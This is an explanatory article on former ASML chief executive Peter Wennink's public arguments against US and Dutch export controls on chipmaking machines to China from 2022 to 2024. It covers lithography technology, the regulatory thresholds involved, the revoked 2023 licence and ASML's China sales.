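# Peter Wennink of ASML on US and Dutch export controls on chipmaking machines, 2022–2024

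## ASML's machines and the American pressure on the Netherlands and Japan

Peter Wennink is the Dutch former chief executive of ASML, the world's largest maker of lithography machines, which use light to project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers during chipmaking. He joined ASML from the accounting firm Deloitte as finance chief in 1999, became chief executive in 2013 and retired on 24 April 2024, according to DatacenterDynamics' *ASML CEO Peter Wennink retires, replaced by Christophe Fouquet*. During his last years as chief executive, the United States was campaigning to keep advanced chipmaking out of China. From 2022 the campaign extended to the older machines that ASML still sold there. Wennink argued in public that wider limits were unfair, did not serve their stated purpose and would push China to build its own machines.

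ASML, based in the Dutch town of Veldhoven, matters so much to American policy because its customers have almost no other supplier. It is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the most advanced kind. Its only rival in immersion machines, which are one generation older, is Nikon of Japan. ASML sold 81 immersion machines in 2021 and Nikon sold four, according to a Chinese brokerage's count cited in Bloomberg's *US Wants Dutch Supplier to Stop Selling Chipmaking Gear to China* (2022).

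### How the machines print a chip

A lithography machine is essentially a projector. Light passes through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern of one chip layer at four times its final size. The optics shrink the image and focus it on a photosensitive wafer, then the machine shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy. According to ASML, a finished chip takes 100 or more such rounds, and chipmakers use EUV machines for the finest layers and deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for the rest. A factory that owns EUV machines therefore still needs DUV ones.

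How fine a detail the machine can print depends on a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML gives as

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD is the size of the smallest feature, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k1 covers everything else in the process and has a physical minimum of 0.25. To print finer detail, an engineer can shorten the wavelength, raise the aperture or lower k1 towards that minimum.

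DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre) or longer. In a "dry" machine, which has air between the lens and the wafer, the aperture cannot exceed 1, so the limit under the formula is about 48 nanometres. In 2003 ASML developed immersion, which replaces the air with a layer of water. This raises the aperture to 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*, and lowers the theoretical limit to about 36 nanometres. The machines print features of 38 nanometres, according to ASML's *Light & lasers*.

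EUV machines instead shorten the wavelength to 13.5 nanometres. Even with an aperture of 0.33, the formula then allows features of about 10 nanometres. But they are far more difficult to build. Most materials absorb EUV light, so ASML had to replace the lenses with mirrors in a vacuum. A laser produces the light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second.

A chipmaker without EUV can still get below 38 nanometres by multi-patterning, which means printing one layer in several passes, with extra deposition and etching. In one exposure, an immersion machine can print lines whose centres are, at the closest, 76 nanometres apart. The factory can then narrow those lines by etching and print a second set in the gaps, which leaves the centres 38 nanometres apart.

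The method works only if the second set is placed accurately. If it is a few nanometres off, one gap becomes too narrow and the next too wide. With a larger error, the lines touch and the chip fails. Overlay measures how closely a machine aligns a new pattern with the one below, and a smaller figure is better. It matters for any chip because dozens of layers must line up to the nanometre, as Middleton (2023) notes in *Overachieving with overlay control*. It matters most to chipmakers that multi-pattern, which is why export law later included an overlay figure.

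The industry first made 7-nanometre-class chips by multi-patterning. (The "7" is a label for a generation of processes; nothing on the chip needs to measure 7 nanometres.) AnandTech's *TSMC Kicks Off Volume Production of 7nm Chips* reported that Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, produced them with 193-nanometre DUV light and triple and quadruple patterning. TSMC's first process to use EUV went into volume production only in the second quarter of 2019, and TSMC (2019) said the original process had by then been running for more than a year.

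Multi-patterning costs more. A leading-edge process can need up to twice as many exposures, takes longer to develop and leaves smaller margins of error, according to *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law*. But a country that cannot buy EUV machines can still make 7-nanometre chips this way if it has good immersion machines and is willing to pay. American officials had dealt with EUV by 2019, and they turned next to this remaining route.

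### The EUV licence, 2018–2019

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML an export licence for one EUV machine worth $150 million. Such a licence allows a company to ship a listed product to a named customer abroad. ASML never named the Chinese buyer, but press reports identified it as SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* describes the American effort to stop the sale, based on accounts from people who knew of it.

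American officials first tried to find a way to block the sale themselves. Under the de minimis rule, US export law can reach a foreign-made product bound for China if American components make up more than 25 per cent of its value. The Commerce Department audited the EUV machine and, according to one source, found it below the threshold, so American officials had to persuade the Dutch government to act. The two governments held at least four rounds of talks. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte in June 2019 to stop the sale, and on 18 July, during Rutte's visit to the White House, American officials gave him an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology.

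The licence had already expired unused on 30 June 2019, and the Dutch government did not renew it. Some later accounts, including *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy* (van der Lugt and van der Putten, 2022), describe the Dutch as revoking licences, but in 2019 the government only let one run out. It did revoke a licence in January 2024. In January 2020 the US ambassador confirmed that Washington wanted to discourage exports of chip technology to China (DutchNews.nl, *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China*, 2020). No EUV machine has gone to a Chinese customer since.

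### From EUV to DUV

Wider controls were proposed publicly well before they became policy. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by the US Congress, recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan align their export licensing and refuse licences by default for both EUV and immersion DUV machines. The commission wanted to slow Chinese production of 7- and 5-nanometre chips at scale. It also wanted to limit Chinese production of all chips at 16 nanometres and below, the range it judged most useful for advanced AI, by making it harder for Chinese firms to repair or replace their existing equipment.

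On 5 July 2022 Bloomberg reported that American officials were lobbying the Dutch to stop DUV sales to China, mainly of immersion machines. The matter had come up during a visit by Deputy Commerce Secretary Don Graves in late May and early June, when he also met Wennink in Veldhoven. ASML opposed a ban. Wennink had said earlier that year that DUV was already a mature technology, and the machines make many of the ordinary chips in cars, phones and computers.

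The Dutch government confirmed little. A member of parliament asked whether Graves had requested a DUV ban on 1 June, and the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, replied in November that the conversation was confidential. In the same answers, printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2022), she agreed that the proposed ban might have economic as well as security motives and said the cabinet took this into account.

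### The American rule of 7 October 2022

Washington then acted alone, announcing new export controls on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, summarised them in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Sellers now needed a licence to send China certain high-performance computing chips, or computers that contained them, and the rules also covered some chips made outside the United States.

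For toolmakers the rule turned on what a Chinese factory produced. It set thresholds for three kinds of chip:

- logic chips of 16 or 14 nanometres or below, if they use the newer non-planar transistors;
- DRAM, the short-term memory in computers, of 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

Anyone supplying a factory above these thresholds needed a licence. The department would refuse by default if the factory's owner was Chinese and decide case by case if the owner was a multinational. Gregory Allen and Emily Benson's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the rule also required a licence to supply any customer in China with 11 listed types of tool used only in advanced production.

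SMIC is an example of how the two parts worked together. Its 14-nanometre plants could expect to get no American equipment, since even general-purpose tools fell under the presumption of denial. Its 28-nanometre plants could still buy general-purpose tools, but none of the 11 listed types. Allen and Benson read this as a deliberate offer to let China keep making older chips if the factories concerned gave up on advanced ones.

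From 12 October, the rule also required "US persons", a legal term that covers citizens, permanent residents and American companies, to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production at Chinese plants. Another provision required licences for items that would help China develop or produce its own chipmaking equipment.

The effects showed within days. Applied Materials, a large American toolmaker, said it would lose roughly $400 million of sales in one quarter, as Whalen reported in *Western suppliers cut ties with Chinese chipmakers as U.S. curbs bite*. ASML told its US employees to stop serving customers in China while it studied the rules, according to TechCentral's *ASML tells US employees to stop working with customers in China* (2022).

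But ASML kept shipping machines from the Netherlands. In the company's quarterly results on 19 October, Wennink said that by its first assessment nothing had changed for these shipments (ASML, 2022). His finance chief, Roger Dassen, told investors this was because ASML was a European company with limited US technology in its products (Bloomberg, 2022). *The European front of the war over microchips*, a later overview by the Polish think tank OSW, states that the American restrictions also applied to ASML because it used American technology. That is true of ASML's American staff, but ASML's own reading is the better guide for machines shipped from Veldhoven, and it is consistent with the months American diplomats then spent in The Hague.

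### Why Washington needed both allies

The October rule had two weaknesses. The first concerned the equipment that American firms could no longer sell to China. Dutch and Japanese companies had largely stayed out of those product lines, because competing with the American leaders would have cost billions for a small share of the market. Without American competition in China, developing substitutes might become profitable. Allen and Benson estimate that China would have needed decades to replace the American tools alone, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. They give no calculation for either figure, though it is hard to dispute that such help would have saved time. If Dutch or Japanese companies had supplied substitutes, American companies would have lost revenue and faced stronger competitors, while Chinese factories would still have obtained the tools they needed.

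The other gap was lithography, where the United States had little to withhold. In 2019, Dutch and Japanese firms held more than 99 per cent of the world market for the machines that print patterns on wafers. Japan also dominates the equipment that processes the light-sensitive coating on wafers, a speciality of Tokyo Electron, one of the world's largest makers of chipmaking equipment.

A deal with only one of the two countries would have left China another source of machines. If the Dutch alone had stopped immersion sales, Chinese buyers could have turned to Nikon. Van der Lugt and van der Putten wrote in December 2022 that Nikon was already promoting its machines in China as free of American technology, and that some Chinese companies had switched. They also pointed out that a joint ban would mostly hurt ASML and so suited Nikon. At four immersion machines a year, Nikon could not have replaced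 ASML quickly, but a Dutch government was unlikely to give up sales that a competitor could take.

### The understanding of January 2023

American, Dutch and Japanese officials met on 27 January 2023, and the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. None of the three governments published the terms. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because details remained open. According to *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, the Dutch and Japanese governments feared Chinese retaliation, and for similar reasons each chose to draft its own measures instead of copying the American text.

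People with knowledge of the talks confirmed to CSIS that the allies would not fill the gaps American toolmakers had left and would restrict advanced lithography. Allen and Benson could only guess at the cutoff, which they put at immersion DUV. The Dutch rules that took effect that September largely matched their guess.

The export control list that the allies already shared did not cover immersion lithography machines. It belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and other states coordinate controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. The list covered lithography machines with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres or a calculated resolution of 45 nanometres or less. Immersion machines use light of exactly 193 nanometres. Their resolution under the list's method, the Rayleigh formula with k1 fixed at 0.35, was 50 nanometres,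 although chipmakers reach 38 in practice. The method also ignored multi-patterning. Changing the list requires consensus, and Russia, a member, had made clear that it would veto any change, so each government would have to write national rules.

ASML had no representative at the talks. *Pivotal chipmaking player ASML is about to help the U.S.* (Meyer, 2023) quotes Wennink as calling them "geopolitical, not geobusiness", though he added that the company was part of the discussion and had the job of explaining how the industry worked. The day after the meeting, ASML (2023) said it expected no material effect on its forecast for the year and reminded investors that its business in China was mostly in mature chips, which are older and coarser.

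Japan moved first, issuing rules on 23 May 2023 that took effect on 23 July. They require a licence for every destination, according to CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. The IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* lists 23 types of equipment covered by the rules: 11 for deposition, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for annealing and inspection.

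ASML's sales to China were about €2.16 billion in 2022, almost unchanged from 2021. The company's *Q4 2022 financial results* show total sales of €21.2 billion, of which €5.7 billion came from servicing and upgrading machines already in use. China therefore accounted for about 10 per cent of total sales and 14 per cent of machine sales. South China Morning Post's *Dutch lithography gear giant ASML expects steady China sales in 2023* mistakenly gives the 14 per cent as a share of total revenue. Chinese firms also accounted for some 15 per cent of a €40 billion order backlog, or around €6 billion. Wennink told Reuters in January 2023 that he expected sales to China that year to be "about the same".

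## Wennink's case that wider controls were unfair and missed their purpose

Wennink made most of his case in one interview, which the Dutch newspaper NRC published on 13 December 2022. A week earlier, a press report had said that the Netherlands would join the American controls. Two cabinet officials had said publicly that the country would not copy them one to one, according to van Gerven's *ASML CEO Wennink calls fairness of US export controls into question*. Wennink thought ASML had done its share. He said it "has already sacrificed", as translated in Reuters' *Dutch chip equipment maker ASML's CEO questions U.S. export rules on China* (2022), or "has already surrendered", as translated in Bloomberg's *ASML Chief Pushes Back on Chip Gear Export Restrictions to China* (2022).

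Wennink was speaking for a company that sold China about €2 billion of equipment a year, and his job was to protect those sales. That is a good reason to check his figures and look for what he left out, but it does not determine whether his arguments are sound.

### Unequal burden

Wennink's complaint about fairness started with EUV machines. Techzine's *ASML CEO questions export restrictions* quotes him as saying that they accounted for half of ASML's revenue and that the company could no longer supply them to China. He said China now provided 15 per cent of ASML's sales, compared with 25 or sometimes more than 30 per cent at American toolmakers.

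He also argued that the Americans had gained from the EUV ban. Without EUV, SMIC had to rely on multi-patterning, which takes more deposition and etching. American firms supply most of the advanced tools for those steps. According to the passage quoted in Innovation Origins' *Chinese export ban on ASML is shortsighted, hypocritical, and counterproductive*, Wennink thought this explained why American suppliers earned up to a third of their sales in China.

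EUV brought in half of ASML's revenue worldwide, but that figure doesn't measure the sales ASML lost in China, because nobody knows how many machines China would have bought. ASML also had a waiting list of around two years, as Meyer reported in January 2023, so it could sell to others the machines it could not sell to China.

The claim about multi-patterning is sound as engineering, but Wennink did not estimate how much of the American sales it explains. Factories need etching and deposition tools for every kind of chip, including those made without multi-patterning. Multi-patterning also creates demand for lithography machines because it takes extra exposures. Van der Lugt and van der Putten wrote that Chinese demand for DUV machines rose after the EUV ban and made up 34 per cent of ASML's sales in the first quarter of 2022. That quarter was unusual, since ASML's Chinese sales for the whole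 year were flat, but ASML was still one of the companies supplying machines for the workaround.

The bigger problem with Wennink's argument is that, at the time of the interview in December 2022, the newer restrictions fell more heavily on American companies. The US rule of 7 October had cut American toolmakers off from advanced Chinese-owned plants, while ASML was still shipping immersion machines to China. The American companies had more to lose because China accounted for a larger share of their sales. Washington could also reply that without Dutch and Japanese limits, foreign competitors might take over the business that American firms had just given up.

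Wennink's comparison therefore holds for the period from 2019 to October 2022. He put it that way himself in January 2023, when he noted that Lam Research and Applied Materials had faced no similar restrictions until that October, according to the South China Morning Post.

Some analysts thought the October rule was itself uneven. Van der Lugt and van der Putten argued that it focused on lithography and deposition, where European firms are strong, and left out etching, where American firms lead. IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* likewise states that Washington added etching only after Dutch companies complained. Etching cannot have been missing from the whole rule, which covered any equipment going to an advanced Chinese plant. At most, it was missing from the separate list of 11 tool types. If so, American firms could go on selling etching tools to China's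 older plants.

Van der Lugt and van der Putten also doubted that Washington would apply its rules evenly. According to documents it released in 2021, the Commerce Department had approved more than nine in ten licence applications from SMIC's suppliers and 69 per cent of those to supply Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. Dutch companies told the two analysts privately that their American competitors got licences faster and more often. This is anecdotal evidence from interested parties, but the worry is reasonable, because officials who decide case by case can treat two companies under the same rule very differently.

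### Selling the chips but not the machines

In the same interview Wennink called the policy contradictory, because American firms could sell Chinese customers chips made with EUV machines while ASML could not sell those customers the machines. "American chip manufacturers have no problem with China as a customer," he said. In a longer translation that a reader posted in Slashdot's *Dutch Chip Equipment Maker ASML's CEO Pushes Back Against US Export Rules*, he applies the point to AI. He says that AI needs the most advanced chips and that China cannot make them without EUV, yet those chips "are simply sold, also to the Chinese".

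Wennink's point was already out of date for the chips that most worried US officials, because the October rule required licences for certain high-performance computing chips. It was still true of other chips made with EUV, such as phone processors.

There is also a case for controlling machines more strictly than chips, because a lithography machine keeps making new chips for years. If a government allows chip exports and later stops them, the buyer is left with an ageing stock. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines to keep expanding for three years, which would weaken any ban on new sales. Washington can therefore allow chip sales to China and withhold the machines without contradicting itself.

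But that defence works only if the chips on sale are not the main danger. If Washington fears what China might do with AI, selling it AI chips creates a more immediate risk than selling it the machines to make them. ASML raised this again in written replies to the Dutch news programme Nieuwsuur (2025), noting that China could buy advanced chips, for instance from Nvidia, as far as the American government allowed. A year later Nvidia was still selling advanced AI chips to China under some restrictions, according to IO+, while Congress considered new limits on ASML's older machines. Wennink's charge of inconsistency over AI chips was weak in December 2022 but has since become stronger.

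### The age of military chips

Wennink accepted that Americans could decide for themselves what counted as national security. But he said it was "common knowledge" that the chip technology in purely military applications was usually 10 to 15 years old, and that China could still buy the machines to make such chips. If he was right, limits on newer machines would do little to keep chips out of Chinese weapons.

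The word "purely" matters here, because the governments' stated grounds were wider. American officials had argued since 2018 that the most advanced chips could end up in highly advanced weapons, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wanted to limit the chips most useful for AI, which has both civilian and military uses. In the Netherlands, the cabinet had set out three goals for controlling chip technology in a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, on 1 December 2022, twelve days before the interview:

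- to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses, such as military deployment or weapons of mass destruction;
- to avoid undesirable strategic dependencies;
- to preserve Dutch technological leadership and Western standards.

Wennink's point about old military chips does not address the concerns about dependence and leadership. Those concerns give some support to critics who saw economic motives, since a technological lead is also worth money. The cabinet, however, described national security as the starting point for all three goals.

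The trade ministry was more specific about weapons in the explanatory note to its 2023 rules, published in the Staatscourant as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023). It argued that chips with an advanced architecture could make a crucial contribution to certain advanced military applications, and that buyers outside the EU might use them to develop high-grade weapon systems. But it named no weapons, and Wennink offered no evidence for his figure of 10 to 15 years. The intelligence report that American officials gave Rutte in 2019 may have contained some evidence, but it was classified, so outsiders cannot tell which side was right about the chips in modern weapons.

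Wennink's premise could also support wider controls, because if armies mostly use older chips, a government worried about the Chinese army has a reason to restrict older machines too. In late 2025, Nieuwsuur reported that ASML had sold a component in 2024 to a research institute of CETC, a Chinese state group that develops technology for missiles and drones. According to Techzine, Nieuwsuur also found that ASML had delivered a DUV machine that February to a quantum institute in Shenzhen. The institute studies highly accurate sensing, which could help to detect submarines.

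ASML replied that the items on Nieuwsuur's list were older, generic parts and materials that needed no licence. The Dutch foreign ministry told Nieuwsuur (2025) that supplying China's defence industry was undesirable, but that companies were in principle free to export goods outside the controls. Because the EU's arms embargo on China is only a political declaration, exporters need not report a suspected military use unless it might involve weapons of mass destruction.

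Sanne van der Lugt, one of the two analysts who had warned about the burden on European firms, attacked the programme's reporting in *ASML deserved better*, pointing out that it did not establish which parts ASML had delivered or for which systems. Nieuwsuur also could not determine which products the resulting chips went into. Its findings are evidence that ASML's goods reached institutes with military links, but they do not prove that the goods helped to build a weapon.

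### The cost to everyone

On 25 January 2023 Wennink told Bloomberg, in an interview carried by The Edge Malaysia, that export controls would "create levels of disruption" and reduce efficiency and innovation. "It will affect all of us," he said. He also criticised the American limits on US persons working with Chinese chipmakers, which he said caused "all kinds of issues for people and for companies".

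When he presented ASML's annual results, Wennink said that China made between 15 and 25 per cent of the world's chips and that Europe would need about five years to build the factories to replace that output. Wennink also warned, according to Meyer, that a broad ban could disrupt supplies for cars, computers, smartphones and energy infrastructure. China's semiconductor industry association similarly warned in February that further controls would harm the world economy and consumers everywhere (Kitco, 2023).

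How much of this would happen depended on how broad the controls were, and the Dutch chose narrow ones. When the government described them in March 2023, ASML said in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) that it expected no material effect. The trade ministry expected 24 licence applications at the start and 20 a year after that. Controls on that scale seem unlikely to have removed much of China's share of world output.

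In January 2023, Wennink also said that the first effect of the American rules was to push Chinese chipmakers to invest in more capacity for slightly less sophisticated chips. This counts against his warning of shortages, because such investment would add to the supply of mature chips, which cars and appliances need.

His claim about efficiency is harder to dispute, because if each bloc builds its own factories, the world pays for some of them twice. ASML stood to gain from this for a while, since more factories need more machines. Wennink admitted that the drive for technological sovereignty was on balance positive for his company, "but that's a bit selfish". The same week, ASML forecast that its sales would grow by more than 25 per cent in 2023. This part of his case is less self-interested than the rest, because the cost he described would fall mainly on others.

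### "Ideology" and the MATCH Act

Wennink retired in April 2024 and spoke more bluntly that July in an interview with the Dutch radio station BNR. He said discussions about the chip restrictions rested on "ideology" and not on facts, numbers or data. ASML had had customers and staff in China for 30 years, he said, "so you also have obligations". He said he had lobbied against tighter controls where he could, but had also complained to senior Chinese politicians when he felt ASML's intellectual property was not respected. Sterling (2024) reported for Reuters that Wennink said officials in Washington may have thought he was a friend of China. He rejected the label and said he was a friend to his customers, suppliers, employees and shareholders.

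He has since taken positions that Beijing would not welcome. In October 2026 he called for European import quotas or levies if China did not limit its export surpluses, according to *Ex-ASML-topman pleit voor importheffingen China* (Monterie, 2026).

Wennink's charge of ideology is less convincing. He thought the Biden administration could have reached very different conclusions from the figures, according to Techzine's *Former ASML CEO Wennink*, but he did not say which figures. Sales data cannot show how dangerous a rival might become in ten years, and a government has to make that judgement on incomplete evidence. Wennink's successor, Christophe Fouquet, instead accused the US that September of restrictions that had become more economically motivated over time, and said the national security case was "getting harder and harder" to make (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML CEO calls out US export curbs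 as “economically motivated”*).

By 2026 Wennink was also blaming Europe. He said in the podcast *De Atlantische Blik* that the United States had recognised ASML's strategic importance before the Netherlands and the rest of Europe did, ANP's *Oud-topman Wennink verwijt Europa nalatigheid bij beschermen ASML* (2026) reported on 30 November. He said European governments should have used far more of their political weight and told Washington that ASML was theirs and that the Americans should keep their hands off.

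Van der Lugt and van der Putten had already urged the Dutch in December 2022 to seek backing from France, Germany and the EU and to negotiate at the European level. This might not have worked, because ASML's machines contain some American technology, which allows the United States to apply its own law to them.

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to bring their controls on DUV machines into line with American ones. If they did not, the United States would impose restrictions itself. The bill would also bar ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers. The bill is based on the premise that allied rules are looser than American ones, the reverse of Wennink's complaint in 2022.

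Its supporters are also concerned about older chips. According to the EUISS, the EU's security studies institute, its analyst Joris Teer told the magazine Knack that Congress hopes to curb China's growing share of the market for mature chips, which are essential for drones, power grids and medical equipment.

ASML expects China to provide around 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, and its finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent, according to IO+. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the Dutch government has called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. The government prefers to decide on licences case by case. On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated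 to".

Congress had not passed the bill by the start of December 2026. Its backers want to attach it to the annual defence bill that month, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026). Sjoerdsma said the bill was not certain to pass, but the cabinet was preparing for it.

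## The 2023 rules, the revoked licence and Wennink's last months in office

After the understanding of January 2023, the Dutch government had to write its own rule. The trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced it in a letter to parliament on 8 March. The "most advanced" immersion machines would need a licence. ASML had no exact definition of that phrase but correctly took it to mean the NXT:2000i and later models. The government published the regulation on 30 June, and it took effect on 1 September.

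### How the Dutch regulation works

EU countries share a list of civilian goods that have possible military uses and need an export licence. A member state can add its own goods for reasons of public security, as the Dutch did. The regulation in the Staatscourant bans exporting listed chipmaking equipment without a licence from the trade minister. "Export" here means sending goods outside the EU, so ASML can still ship any machine to a factory in Germany.

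The exporter applies to Dutch Customs for a licence and names the destination, recipient and end user. Customs can also ask for the sales contract and a statement of what the buyer will do with the machine. The minister then grants or refuses the licence and can attach conditions.

The text does not mention China. *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023) calls the measure "country-neutral". Sales to Taiwan and China therefore both need a licence, and the minister distinguishes between them when deciding on applications.

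Article 5 lists three grounds on which the minister can withdraw a licence:

- the exporter supplied incorrect or incomplete information;
- the exporter broke the licence's conditions;
- considerations of national foreign and security policy give reason to do so.

The third ground, Article 5(c), does not require the exporter to be at fault, so ASML could follow every condition and still lose a licence before the machine left Veldhoven.

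The regulation also covers some deposition equipment, specially designed parts, and the software and technical knowledge needed to use the listed machines. A Chinese factory that already owns a listed machine may therefore depend on Dutch licences to keep it running.

### Where the limit fell

A machine that uses light of 193 nanometres or longer needs a Dutch licence only if it can print features of 45 nanometres or less and its overlay is 1.50 nanometres or less.

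The regulation calculates the first figure with the Rayleigh formula and a k1 of 0.25. For an immersion machine, this gives

0.25 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometres

which is well under the limit. Dry machines, at about 48 nanometres, stay outside. The Dutch kept the 45-nanometre limit of the Wassenaar list but brought immersion machines within reach by lowering k1 from 0.35.

ASML's immersion machines all pass the resolution test, so whether one needs a licence depends on its overlay. The regulation uses "dedicated chuck overlay", the misalignment between layers printed by the same machine. In ASML's test, the machine prints a grid of 49 marks in one layer, repeats the grid in the next layer, and measures how far each pair of marks is out of line (Raaijmakers, 2021). The older NXT:1980Di has a specified overlay of 1.6 nanometres, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*. The figures for the next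 two models are from Raaijmakers, and the figure for the last is from ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i*.

| Machine | Overlay (nm) | Dutch licence needed from September 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| NXT:1980Di | 1.6 | No |
| NXT:2000i | 1.4 | Yes |
| NXT:2050i | 1.0 | Yes |
| NXT:2100i | 0.9 | Yes |

The NXT:1980Di fell outside the Dutch licensing rules by a tenth of a nanometre. ASML recommends the machine on its product page for multi-patterning and for volume production of advanced chips. So ASML could still sell Chinese chipmakers a machine suited to making 7-nanometre-class chips without EUV, and it needed no Dutch licence to do so.

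One reason to leave the model out of the order was that it also makes ordinary chips. Schreinemacher said she had drafted the order as precisely as possible to avoid unnecessary disruption to chip production worldwide. But a limit based on the machine alone cannot distinguish a factory that uses it to make car chips from one that makes advanced processors.

### The American rule of October 2023

On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department issued a revised rule under which controls depended on the factory as well as the machine. It took effect a month later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) lists immersion machines in two bands by overlay, one up to 1.50 nanometres and the other above 1.50 and up to 2.4. The NXT:1980Di, at 1.6, falls into the second.

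The machine was Dutch, however, and could fall outside US law if its American content did not exceed the usual de minimis threshold of 25 per cent. The bureau cut the threshold to zero for machines in the second band that were going to a plant developing or producing advanced chips. Any American content was then enough to bring such a machine under US law, as the law firm K&L Gates explains in *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls on Semiconductors and Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023).

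The bureau made one exception to the zero threshold, for exporting countries with an equivalent control of their own. The Netherlands did not yet control machines with an overlay above 1.50 nanometres, so ASML needed an American licence to send an NXT:1980Di to an advanced Chinese plant. If the Dutch extended their list to cover these machines, their government would again decide on these exports. This gave it a reason to adopt a control it had left out months earlier.

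Wennink discussed the rule with investors on 18 October. "In principle, the 1980 series will be subject to export control regulations," he said, as quoted by the market research firm TrendForce, but the controls would apply only when customers used the machines for advanced chips. According to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), he said this affected only a handful of Chinese plants and that ASML could ship freely to the great majority of its customers there. When an analyst asked whether Washington might add more plants, Wennink thought it possible but said the geopolitical situation would have to change first, because the existing limits had resulted from long talks between the three governments.

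Controls that depend on which factory uses a machine are harder to enforce than controls on a machine model. One commenter on the American rules warned that a Chinese chipmaker could resell equipment, or a whole production line, to a maker of military products. The bureau acknowledged that transfers inside China were a concern, but replied that they already needed American permission and that equipment suppliers typically had staff on site.

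### The revoked licence

When the Dutch regulation took effect, ASML already had the licences it needed to ship the NXT:2000i and later models to China until the end of 2023, according to Global Times' *ASML obtains licenses to continue chip tool export to China* (2023). In practice, Chinese buyers had four months to take delivery, because ASML expected to get essentially no licences to supply them from 1 January 2024, as TMTPost's *ASML* (2023) reported.

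Some of them lost the last part of that period. In ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), dated 1 January, the company said that the Dutch government had "recently" revoked part of a licence for shipping NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines in 2023, affecting a small number of customers in China. TechNode's *ASML forecasts 10-15% sales drop in Chinese market this year* (2024) dates the revocation to 1 January, but that was the day ASML announced it.

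The account of American involvement comes from unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *US Pressured Netherlands to Block China-Bound Chip Machinery* (2024). They said that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called the Dutch government late in 2023, and that Dutch officials asked the Americans to contact ASML directly. American officials then asked the company to stop some scheduled shipments immediately, and ASML cancelled a limited number of them. Bloomberg could not establish how many machines this involved. The White House National Security Council and the Dutch foreign ministry declined to comment.

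ASML confirmed the revocation in a statement published after Bloomberg's report. It said it had recently discussed the scope of the American rules with the US government, but it did not mention a request to cancel shipments. The two accounts are compatible, since ASML could have held machines back at Washington's request while the Dutch government withdrew permission to ship them. Neither gives the date of the revocation, so the order of events is unclear.

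ASML also did not say which legal ground the government had used. Article 5(c) is the most likely, because nobody suggested that ASML had given false information or broken the licence's conditions. The timing also points to security policy, since a few months earlier Huawei had launched a phone with a 7-nanometre chip that, according to Bloomberg, SMIC had made with ASML's immersion machines.

The revocation cost ASML little because the licence had only weeks left. But it showed Chinese customers that a Dutch licence could be revoked before it expired. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of "hegemony" and urged the Dutch to respect the spirit of the contract.

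### Sales to China in 2023 and 2024

Wennink had expected sales to China in 2023 to be about the same as the year before, but they roughly tripled. According to Bloomberg, China's share of ASML's sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter to 24 per cent in the second and nearly half in the third. For the whole year it was 29 per cent of machine sales, just behind Taiwan's 30 per cent. Machine sales totalled about €22 billion, so China's share was worth more than €6 billion, up from €2.16 billion in 2022.

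Bloomberg attributed the jump to stockpiling before the controls took full effect. Chinese customs data showed that imports of lithography machines from July to November had risen more than fivefold, to $3.7 billion.

ASML said it was catching up on old orders. At the annual results on 24 January 2024, its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that Chinese customers had placed most of the orders by the end of 2022. For a couple of years, ASML could deliver only 40 to 50 per cent of what they ordered because demand elsewhere was high. When other customers delayed their purchases in 2023, it had machines to spare for China, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*.

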